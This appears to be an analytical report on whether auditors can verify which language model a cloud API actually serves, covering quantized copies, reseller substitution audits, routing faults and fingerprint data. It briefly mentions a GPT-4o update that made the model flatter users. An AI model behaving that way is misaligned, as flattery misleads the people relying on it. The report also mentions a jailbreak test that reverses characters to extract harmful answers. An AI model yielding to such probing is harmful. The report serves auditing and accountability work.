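# Can an outside auditor verify which AI model a cloud API is serving?

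## What does the model name in an API response refer to?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Most people and firms that use one don't run it on their own machines. They send text to a provider that runs the model, using an application programming interface (API), which is a fixed format for one program to make requests of another. They pay by the amount of text sent and received. Each response includes a model name. Prices depend on that name, and so do the benchmark scores, safety evaluations and research papers that cite the model. The provider supplies the name, and an outside auditor who wants to check it must first decide what would make it correct.

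### One call, from request to answer

OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* shows a minimal exchange. The request has a "model" field set to "gpt-6-astra" and a list of messages ending with a greeting. The response contains an ID, a timestamp, a token count for billing, a greeting in return, and a "model" field also set to "gpt-6-astra". The page lists the type of this returned field as a string, meaning plain text.

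When a customer sends a request to the API, a router, which is software that spreads requests over many machines, picks one machine to handle it. The serving software on that machine assembles the text that the model will read. It may put a system prompt, which contains instructions from the provider that the customer never sees, before the customer's message. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model uses its weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A safety filter may then remove some of the result.

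Picking the next token at random according to those probabilities is sampling. Some APIs let the customer see the odds, as log-probabilities: the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token. In a worked example on the OpenAI page, the reply opens with "Hello" at a log-probability of −0.317, which is a probability of 73%, and the runner-up "Hi" stands at −1.319, or 27%. A setting called temperature reshapes the odds before the draw. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it has

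$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Hello" would rise from 73% to about 88%, and close to 0 the most likely token is chosen nearly every time. The log-probabilities of all nine tokens in that example add up to about −0.41, so the whole sentence had a probability of about two thirds at temperature 1. A server that kept using the same weights would return some other greeting about one time in three, so two different answers to the same question are not evidence of two different models.

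The serving software writes the model name into the reply. In vLLM, an open-source program that many hosts use to serve models, the operator can set the name with the `--served-model-name` option. The server then returns the first name on the operator's list, whatever weights it has loaded. The option has ordinary uses, such as replacing a long file path with something readable, but it would also let a host load a model with 8 billion weights and return the name of one with 70 billion. Some APIs also return a "system fingerprint" to identify the setup behind an answer. vLLM derives it from the software version and settings by default, but the operator can replace it with any string. OpenAI has marked this field as deprecated in its own API.

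### Names, aliases, snapshots and hashes

The model name in an API request works as an address that routes the request to a service. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, write $r(i;c)$ for the configuration that a customer reaches by using the identifier $i$ in circumstances $c$, such as a particular time, region or account tier. The identifier is stable over a set of circumstances $C$ if $r(i;c)$ is the same configuration for every $c$ in $C$. A model name can be stable for one customer over an afternoon but unstable over a year, or across two continents on the same day.

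Providers offer model names with different degrees of stability. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer release. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved to the newest version within a week of its release. A dated snapshot name includes a date and refers to one frozen release. A name without a date can be either an alias or the name of a frozen release. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` refers to a frozen release, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with that generation.

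Both kinds of name depend on the provider keeping a promise, but a hash does not. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a file, and changing even one weight in the file changes the string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Ristea and Mavroudis compare this to Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. A Git tag such as "release 2" is a label that somebody can move or delete, while a commit's hash is computed from its content and so cannot be reassigned to different content.

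Even if an API reply included a hash, the provider could copy the right hash from a public web page and run a different model. A digital signature does not prevent this. The provider computes the signature from a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The provider can still sign a false name, although the customer then has a record that the provider cannot easily disown. Tying the hash to the computation that produced an answer requires something more, such as trusted hardware that measures what it loads, or a cryptographic proof.

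### Three things "the same model" can mean

In the loosest sense, two services offer the same model if they use the same family and size, such as the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3, which Meta lets anyone download. The weights themselves can still differ. Quantization, for example, stores them at lower precision, which saves memory and slightly changes the answers. DeepInfra, a company that hosts open-weight models, offers an 8-bit copy of this model as *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-Turbo*, and its product page describes "a minor trade-off in accuracy". The product is legitimate because DeepInfra tells customers about the lower precision. Serving the same copy under the plain name without disclosing this would be model substitution.

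A stricter sense requires the same weights at the same precision. That rules out the 8-bit copy and also a fine-tuned variant, which has the same number of weights but different values after further training. Other parts of the service can still affect the answer. Anthropic tells customers that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally produce small differences in behavior. Anthropic also says on the same page that it does not update the "weights or configuration" of an existing ID, so "configuration" there must mean something narrower than the whole service.

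In the strictest sense, "the same model" means the same served configuration: weights, number format, hidden instructions, filters, sampling settings, serving software and routing. Ristea and Mavroudis also include tools, retrieval components and hardware. By this standard, a busy cloud service may not be serving "the same model" from one week to the next, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

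Confusing these senses leads to false accusations. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set the auditor's problem up as a statistical test. Let $P_{spec}(y|x)$ be the probability that the declared model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_{actual}(y|x)$ the probability that the service does. The provider counts as honest if

$$P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x)$$

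for all the prompts in question, and as a substituter if the two differ on some of them. That is a clean definition, but it covers more than weights. A hidden system prompt changes the probabilities too, so a host with exactly the right weights can fail. *AgentProv*, a study of how to audit models that use software tools, documents this failure: *AgentProv* (2026) reports that providers' system prompts cause tests on text to accuse honest hosts of substitution.

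Which meaning of the model name matters depends on the reason for checking it. A customer who suspects overcharging cares mostly about the weights and their precision. Someone relying on a safety evaluation also needs to know about filters and hidden instructions, because they affect what the system refuses to do, and a change to either can invalidate the evaluation even if the weights stay the same.

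### The parties to a single answer

The developer trains the model. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights or shares them with a few chosen hosts, as when Microsoft's Azure cloud serves OpenAI's models. With an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can host it. The cloud host runs the weights and controls the serving software, including the text of the name field. The customer pays to use the model and may never deal with the host.

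That happens when a reseller or gateway forwards the customer's request to a host. OpenRouter's *provider routing* describes how one large gateway chooses among hosts. For each model, it compares the available hosts on price, speed and reliability, then by default picks one at random, with better hosts getting a larger share of the traffic. Two identical requests can thus go to different companies, which may store the weights at different precisions, from 4-bit to 32-bit. OpenRouter's list of precisions also includes "unknown". OpenRouter restricts requests to a given precision only if the customer asks.

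A gateway can also switch to a different model. OpenRouter customers can name fallback models, and by default any error, including downtime, a rate limit or a moderation flag, can send the request to one of them. The response's model field then gives the fallback's name, so the customer can see the change if the gateway and the host behind it both report correctly. Some intermediaries, however, do not want to report the model correctly. *KBF* (2026), which proposes a test for third-party relays, identifies the price gap between flagship and budget models as an incentive to swap them silently, and cites measurement studies that found deceptive model claims.

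The remaining parties are the auditor and the hardware vendor, which makes the processors the model runs on. The vendor matters to the auditor mainly when the evidence is a report signed by the chip.

### A 70-billion-parameter model, or something cheaper

Suppose a customer pays a host for Llama 3.3 70B at full precision, here meaning the 16-bit format in which most current models run. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take 140 gigabytes, more memory than many single graphics processors (GPUs) have. vLLM's deployment notes, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, advise operators who run out of memory on one GPU to use an 8-bit copy of about 70 gigabytes or a 4-bit copy of about 40.

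How much worse is the 4-bit copy? NVIDIA, which publishes one, gives these scores:

| Format | Memory for weights | MMLU (academic knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | ARC Challenge (school science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 140 GB | 83.3 | 95.3 | 93.7 | 92.1 |
| 4-bit | about 40 GB | 81.1 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 92.0 |

On two of the four tests the difference is negligible, and nobody would notice it in conversation. On the mathematics test, errors rise from 4.7 to 7.4 per hundred problems, an increase of more than half, though the score itself changes only slightly. That increase would matter to a customer who runs a million calculations.

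The host saves a moderate amount by serving a lower-precision copy. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · B200 · Precision Comparison*, which measures serving costs on a recent NVIDIA chip, puts the 4-bit copy at 10 to 32% cheaper per token than the 8-bit copy, depending on how fast each user's answer has to arrive. In one setting, the 4-bit copy costs $0.18 per million tokens and the 8-bit copy costs $0.20. The comparison starts from 8 bits, so it does not directly show how much a host that has promised 16 bits would save.

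The host could instead serve a smaller relative, such as a model with 8 billion weights, which needs about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. This would save far more, but the difference would also be much easier to detect. In the earlier Llama 3 generation, Cai and colleagues found that the 8-billion model scored 63 on MMLU and 65 on GSM8K, while the 70-billion model scored 78 and 88. To lower the risk of getting caught, a host could swap models on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies providers that send a fraction $\rho$ of requests to a cheaper substitute and bill them all at the advertised rate, a practice that no single response can reveal.

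A host may also substitute a model for innocent reasons. Cai and colleagues note that a host under heavy load might reroute requests to a less busy variant. The customer still receives something other than the declared model, and from outside this looks the same as a dishonest substitution.

### What the auditor has to compare with

In the Llama case the auditor is in the best available position, because the weights are public. The auditor can download them and run them at 16 bits as a reference copy, or use a copy at a trusted provider. The auditor can then run any prompt on the copy as often as needed and read its exact log-probabilities. The auditor can also create the suspected substitutes, by quantizing the weights to 4 bits or loading the 8-billion-parameter model, and see what their outputs look like. The auditor still lacks the host's hidden prompt and serving software, so the copy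 can stand in for the declared weights but doesn't reproduce the served configuration.

When a customer buys a closed-weight model through a reseller, the auditor can't download the weights. If the developer also sells access directly, the auditor can send the same prompts to both endpoints and compare the replies. *KBF* addresses this situation, comparing an official API with a suspect relay. A match supports the reseller's claim that it forwards requests to the developer's model. It doesn't verify what the developer is serving, because an honest reseller would still match if the developer had switched to a 4-bit copy. If the endpoints differ, the auditor still has to rule out a different snapshot, a hidden prompt or another sampling setting before blaming the reseller.

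In the third position, the auditor has neither a reference copy nor a second endpoint, as when the developer of a closed-weight model is the only one selling it. Auditors often have even less access. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes outside auditors who typically see only a fixed user interface, after the fact, with no control over prompts or sampling and no access to the provider's logs. Such an auditor can keep records and compare this month's answers with last month's, which may reveal a change. But if the developer had served a 4-bit copy under the full-precision name since release, the records would show no change.

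## How often has the served model differed from the declared one?

Nobody has measured how often this happens across the market. The public record consists of one systematic audit of unofficial resellers, several faults and safety measures that companies have themselves disclosed, and one developer's allegation against its rivals. In some of these cases a different model answered, while in others the weights stayed the same but another part of the served configuration changed.

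### Unofficial resellers

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access in every country, and many researchers, most of them in China, buy it through third parties instead. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited these services, which they call shadow APIs. A shadow API sells access to a well-known model using its own account keys, gets around the developer's regional limits, and does not disclose how it routes requests. The definition excludes official channels such as Azure and gateways such as OpenRouter, which disclose their routing.

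To find the services, the team started with papers accepted at two large 2024 conferences, ICLR for machine learning and ACL for language processing. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that called the same API addresses, added any new addresses they found, and repeated the search until no more turned up. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them from peer-reviewed conferences and journals. Of the 17 services, individuals who do not properly identify themselves run 15, and four had closed by the time of writing.

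The team tested eight models at each of three popular services, which it calls A, E and H, for a total of 24 endpoints. All three services offered models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Between September and December 2025, the researchers sent the same benchmark questions three times to each endpoint and to the developer's official API. Service E pools more than 54 upstream suppliers and openly labels some of its endpoints as reverse-engineered, distilled or degraded, but the researchers tested only endpoints that E labeled as official.

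The largest performance gap was on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams, the official API scored 83.82% and the three resellers averaged 36.95%. The worst reseller scored 47.21 percentage points below the official API. Most gaps were much smaller. On science and mathematics questions, service E scored 2.64 points below the official APIs on average, service H 6.46 and service A 9.81.

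To check identity, the researchers used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of crafted questions and compares the replies with those of known models. It names the closest known model and gives a distance. On 11 of the 24 endpoints, or 45.83%, the closest model was not the one the reseller had named. On three more, the name matched but the distance was over 1.25 times that of the official API. The 11 mismatches were:

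| Model named by the reseller | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A, E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A, H | DeepSeek-Chat |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | an earlier DeepSeek-V3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A, E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |

Only the four endpoints in the first three rows fit the simplest kind of fraud, in which a customer pays for a large model and gets a small open-weight one from another developer. For the four endpoints in the last three rows, the matched model costs more than the named one at official prices, so a reseller has no obvious reason to supply it. Those mismatches could be fingerprinting errors, or a reseller may have forwarded requests to whatever model it had available.

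Even the GPT-5 rows are less clear than they look. GPT-5 from services A and E scored only 2 to 8 points below the official API on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a cheap substitute can score nearly as well on standard tests. But in their own tests, Qwen2.5-7B came within two points of GPT-4o-mini on graduate-level science questions and scored only 3% on AIME, against GPT-4o-mini's 14%. A model with 9 billion weights would be unlikely to come close to GPT-5 on AIME. The fingerprint may have correctly detected something unusual in the replies but misidentified their source.

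The researchers also measured LLMmap's errors on six endpoints they built, three serving the named model and three serving a substitute. It wrongly flagged the honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance doesn't explain 11. However, the trial did not include an honest reseller that adds a hidden system prompt, which is the case where *AgentProv* reports false accusations.

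The 47-point gap and the failed identity checks mostly concern different endpoints. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers, even though its MedQA score fell sharply at each. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers served the real model but cut or switched off its thinking budget to save money. The thinking budget is the amount of reasoning the model may write before answering, so this would change the configuration but not the weights. On MedQA, each reseller agreed with the official API between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time. A shared upstream supplier would explain such similar rates, but the researchers say that performance figures alone cannot establish the cause.

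Passing a fingerprint test is also weak evidence that a service is running the declared model. Service A's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below the official API on AIME, yet it passed both the fingerprint test and a separate statistical test that compared its AIME answers with the official ones.

The gaps affect safety research as well as accuracy. When the researchers tried to get harmful answers out of Gemini 2.5 Flash by sending requests with the characters reversed, the official API scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers about 0.67. Someone who ran that evaluation through a reseller would have reported Google's model as safer than it is.

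Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match supports a claim about which model is behind an endpoint but does not prove it or establish the operator's intent. They do not extend the results to the other 14 services, and they did not audit official APIs or disclosed gateways.

### The allegation against Moonshot and DeepSeek

In its September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of answering some of its customers with Anthropic's model Claude. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi model to Claude, mostly to the larger Opus version, and presented the answers as its own. Anthropic does not sell access in China, and it says Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore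 and Japan.

*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that the requests fell within a ten-day observation period. It reports that Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of picking out requests that arrived through third-party coding assistants and forwarding those of selected users to Claude Opus.

The two news accounts differ on whether Moonshot told its users, which decides whether this was model substitution. NDTV Profit writes that Moonshot diverted the requests without telling users, while 林 reports that Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers. Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request sent outside business hours. China's commerce ministry had recently rejected American accusations of industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers), but that is a different charge from answering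 customers with someone else's model.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, since it competes with both companies. It was also unusually well placed to notice, because the forwarded requests arrived on its own servers. Customers could not see the forwarding. According to 林, one customer, an engineer at a large state-owned company, had included internal code and working access credentials in his requests. If DeepSeek did choose which users to forward, it might never have forwarded an outside auditor's test requests.

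### Faults in routing and serving

Providers also misroute requests by mistake. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the best-documented case. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version of the service with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. Requests with short inputs got worse answers from those servers.

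Anthropic names no other model in connection with the misrouted requests and does not say whether the long-context servers held the same weights. The incident therefore shows that Anthropic served a different configuration under the name Sonnet 4, but not that it served a different model.

The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. The share of users was higher than the share of requests partly because each user sends many messages. After one request reached the wrong server, later requests in that conversation usually went there too, so some users were affected much more than others. On Amazon's cloud, misrouting peaked at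 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed under 0.0004%.

Two other bugs overlapped with this one. A misconfiguration on some servers gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in their replies. The other bug was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. Neither bug changed the model's weights, but either could make an honest provider fail a comparison with a reference copy.

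User complaints, which started in early August, revealed all three bugs, though Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, fixed the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix on its own platform on September 16, six weeks after the routing fault began. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic took weeks to find and fix the fault even though it had every log and the exact weights, neither of which an outside auditor has.

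### Safety measures that change who answers, or how

Some providers deliberately switch models when a request looks dangerous. Anthropic did this openly with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. It also built in a hidden safeguard that worked differently, and press accounts have confused the two.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, a model that only vetted partners can use, with additional safeguards. Programs called classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as apparent attempts at distillation. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, then answers the flagged request, and the user gets a notice. On the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can opt in to automatic fallback. The response then records the switch.

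The Decoder reported at launch that the fallback left over 95% of sessions unaffected. The affected share can be much higher for particular kinds of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a refusal, and Opus 4.8 completed them. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic discloses all of this, so it is not model substitution as defined here, but Fable 5's benchmark score partly reflects Opus 4.8's work.

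The hidden safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used for their initial training or designing specialized chips. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the original wording of the system card, which Anthropic has since revised. It said that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model" and that users would not see the safeguard at work. Anthropic would instead make the model less effective through methods such as these:

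- prompt modification, which changes the text that the model reads;
- steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behavior in some direction;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added or altered weights.

So the flagged requests stayed with Fable 5, which answered them in a weakened form. WinBuzzer (2026) described the hidden measure as a safeguard against distillation, but the original system card listed the distillation safeguard among those that users could see. Fortune (2026) distinguished the hidden measure from the visible safeguards. Anthropic did not say which method it used on which requests. Only the third method changes the weights, so it remains unclear whether customers whose requests were flagged got the same weights as everyone else.

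This case came to light because Anthropic disclosed it on one page of its 319-page system card and a reader, Jonathon Ready, drew attention to it. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologized within days. In a June 11 post, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them, whereas invisible ones could target requests more narrowly and let the company ship sooner. Flagged requests about AI development now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice in the apps and return a reason for refusal on the API.

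Without the disclosure, outsiders would have had little chance of finding the safeguard. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. An auditor who drew 1,000 requests at random from all traffic would have had about a one in four chance of including even one affected request:

$$1-(1-0.0003)^{1000}\approx 0.26.$$

And the auditor would then have had to notice that a single answer was worse than it should have been.

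OpenAI introduced a similar measure in ChatGPT in September 2025, announcing that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. When users complained about the switches later that month, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that routing happened message by message and said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. This was a feature of the app, not the API.

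### Changed settings, same weights

A provider can also change how a product behaves without touching the weights or the name. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to several causes, including a caching bug and a change to the system prompt. The new prompt, which Anthropic shipped on April 16 with its model Opus 4.7, included an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran broader tests and found a 3% drop in quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It reversed the change on April 20.

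Users find it hard to tell a change of model from a change in the settings around it. The Japanese article *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2* describes Opus 4.8 as getting noticeably worse at times from mid-June 2026 and then recovering. For lack of evidence, it does not conclude that Anthropic swapped the weights. It lists other things that can change under the same model ID, including the system prompt, the fallback rules, the effort setting and the way Claude Code shortens long conversations. No outside test has settled what happened, and the complaint alone does not show that anything changed on Anthropic's side.

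### From known cases to a rate

The figures in these cases can't be combined into a rate because they count different things. Zhang and colleagues counted endpoints at three resellers chosen partly for their popularity. Anthropic counted requests and users during a fault. Its allegation against Moonshot gives the number of forwarded requests but not Kimi's total traffic.

Known cases are also not a representative sample. Users complain when a substitution makes answers much worse, and a competitor may find one in its logs if the requests pass through its servers. A host that quietly switches from 16-bit to 4-bit weights leaves neither kind of evidence. That switch lowered Llama 3.3's benchmark scores by at most a few points, and Anthropic's own tests failed to detect a loss of similar size in Claude Code for weeks.

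Testing every endpoint in some defined group would avoid this bias, but only for substitutions that the test can detect. Suppose that a test wrongly flags a share $a$ of honest endpoints and misses a share $b$ of dishonest ones. If a share $p$ of all endpoints is dishonest, the test will flag a share

$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}.$$

The estimate of $p$ for the 24 endpoints is about 0.47, using Zhang and colleagues' result of $q = 0.458$ and the error rates they measured for LLMmap ($a = 0.03$, $b = 0.05$). But those error rates come from three blatant substitutions, such as a 9-billion-weight model in place of GPT-5. A fingerprint that distinguishes models may flag a 4-bit copy hardly more often than it flags the original. In that case $1-b$ is close to $a$, the denominator is close to zero, and the flagged share carries almost no information about how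 common 4-bit copies are.

In a 2024 survey, 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. This is the closest available figure to a rate for ordinary commercial hosts. Closed-weight models have no public reference copy to compare against.

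## What can an auditor conclude from the provider's own identifiers and receipts?

An auditor without a reference copy can still collect what the provider publishes about its service, including the model field in each response, the snapshot name, the system card reporting the developer's tests, and, on some APIs, a fingerprint of the setup that produced the response. The provider writes all of these and can revise any of them, so what an auditor can conclude from a change depends on what the provider has promised the change means.

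### The model field and the snapshot name

OpenAI documents the model field of a response as "The model used for the chat completion", but doesn't specify whether "model" means a set of weights or a product. The documentation is more exact about the service tier field, which records whether a request got standard, cheaper or faster processing. The returned value reflects the mode OpenAI actually used, which may differ from the one the customer requested.

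If the model field changes between calls, the auditor learns that the provider's software returned a different name, as happens when an announced fallback takes over. But the model can also change while the field stays the same. In April 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-4o a training update that made it flatter ChatGPT users, then rolled the update back within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the GPT-4o label stayed the same throughout, so users could not tell which version they were talking to.

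Providers offer snapshot names so that customers can, in the words of OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra*, "lock in a specific version of the model". The page lists one snapshot, the undated name `gpt-6-astra`. But OpenAI also uses the word "snapshot" for `chat-latest`, a name that it moved to newer models in June, August and October 2026 and plans to keep moving, according to its *Changelog*.

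A provider can also make a change that matters without changing the model's name. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how the two models received images. It announced the fix and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, but it kept both names, so an auditor who relied on the names alone would have missed the change.

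*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compares the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or versioned names, and five document a name that customers can pin to one snapshot. Only two publish a central list mapping each alias to its current snapshot. DeepSeek has kept the name `deepseek-chat` available since May 2024 while using it for several successive model versions.

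Two measurements suggest that a model's behavior can shift even under a pinned name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much, while varying only the founder's gender, origin and university. One model, `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, was available under the same dated name a year later. It still favored founders from elite universities, but the premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size, and the overall pattern of bias differed significantly. The audit could not establish whether this was version drift, in which the provider changes how it delivers the same model, or product drift, in which it replaces or removes the model, because the name and the response look the same in both cases.

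The other measurement concerns a Claude model with one of the dateless names that Anthropic documents as fixed snapshots. According to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), at a low effort setting the model used its optional reasoning step in 59% of runs in June and in none later. One component of its measured bias halved, while a related component did not change. Anthropic tells customers that unexpected changes under a stable name most likely come from an update to its serving infrastructure. That may well be the explanation here, but a drop from 59% to zero is larger than the "minor differences" Anthropic describes, and customers cannot pin the infrastructure.

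### When a claim stays attached to a system

Auditors of ordinary software rarely have this problem. A report on a router's firmware can include the hash of the file the auditor examined. Anyone with the same kind of router can then hash their own copy to check whether the report applies to it.

Ristea and Mavroudis use this contrast to define what hosted models lack. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of identifiers and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of possible system configurations. A resolution is a mapping

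$$r: \mathcal{I} \to \mathcal{S} \cup \{\bot\},$$

where $\bot$ means that the identifier no longer leads anywhere. With a file hash, the content of the file determines the mapping. With a model name, the provider's router does. When an identifier $i$ is stable over the circumstances $C$, in the sense given earlier, it has referential stability, or $\text{stable}(r,i,C)$ for short. A claim about the system called $i$ is then bound, for use in $C$, if

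$$\text{stable}(r,i,C) \quad\text{and}\quad r(i) \neq \bot.$$

Suppose a research group reports in March that a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and a second group measures 90% in June. If the claim is bound, either the first result was wrong or the two groups measured differently. If it is unbound, a third possibility is that the March result was accurate but the system has since changed, and the second group cannot rule this out.

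A claim can also become unbound because the model's name stops working. Within a year, providers had retired two of the four models that Facchini audited in September 2025 and withdrawn a third from the access route the audit used. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, in documents they can edit. In both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less notice than promised.

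This matters most for system cards, because each card is a long list of claims about one model. The developer writes the card and decides when to revise it. A revision may follow a change in the model or only a change in the wording, as when Anthropic rewrote its account of Fable 5's hidden safeguard. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results. They found no developer, however, for which an outsider could use public information alone to trace an API response to the evaluation of the snapshot that produced it.

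### What 69,600 fingerprints showed

The most detailed identifier that Ristea and Mavroudis found was `system_fingerprint`, a short string that OpenAI sets in the response. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) defined it as an identifier for the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration options. OpenAI said the string would change whenever a customer altered the request settings or OpenAI updated the numerical configuration of its servers, which it expected to do "a few times a year".

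Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the fingerprint field could serve as a stable reference. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six OpenAI model names. They sent requests in batches of 100, always with the same prompt, a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed (a number that makes the random draws as repeatable as possible). All requests came from one account at one US internet address. Since nothing on the customer's side varied, any change in the fingerprint had to come from OpenAI.

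| Model name requested | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 18.8% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o` | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 10.2% | 129 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the most stable model name, a snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints in two months. Each name received 116 batches of identical requests, and four names returned more than 116 distinct fingerprints, so some batches must have returned more than one. Identical requests in the same batch therefore reached setups that OpenAI labeled as different.

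It would be a mistake to read this as OpenAI replacing GPT-4.1 hundreds of times. By OpenAI's definition, the fingerprint is a function of several things at once:

$$F = f(w, h, k, q),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $h$ for the infrastructure, $k$ for other configuration and $q$ for the request settings. The researchers held $q$ constant. If two fingerprints differ, then at least one of $w$, $h$ and $k$ differs, and the string does not reveal which. A fleet with four types of processor, five versions of the serving software and eight combinations of other settings would produce 160 fingerprints from a single set of weights. Ordinary maintenance across a large fleet is a far more plausible source of such numbers than constant retraining, though the data can't exclude a change of weights somewhere among them.

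An unchanged fingerprint would not prove that the model is unchanged either, because OpenAI alone decides what goes into the string and has never published the exact method for generating it.

The fingerprints did follow a pattern, however. The undated name `gpt-4o` shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, which it pointed to at the time according to OpenAI's documentation. `gpt-4.1` shared 156 with its own dated snapshot. The other two snapshots shared none with any other name. This pattern is consistent with fingerprints that depend partly on the model, and it gives the auditor some support for OpenAI's account of where its aliases pointed.

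Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field cannot anchor an evaluation. I agree, because an auditor who recorded a fingerprint in March would have no practical way to reach the same setup in May. However, the names may not have failed the definition of referential stability. An identifier fails only if it leads to *materially* different configurations, and the study counted fingerprints without reporting whether the answers changed with them.

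The six names in the fingerprint study included `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, the model whose bias shifted in Facchini's audit. The study fell between the first and second of that audit's three rounds. A complete log of the model's 163 fingerprints would have shown the auditor that OpenAI's setup varied, as it did for every name in the table, but not which variation altered the investment decisions.

OpenAI has also deprecated the fingerprint field and the seed. Its newer Responses API, which it recommends for new projects, does not return a fingerprint.

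### How a signed receipt works

The identifiers discussed so far are plain text, so any intermediary can rewrite them. A signed receipt lets the customer detect rewriting. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a protocol that adds such a receipt to an existing API's response without altering the rest.

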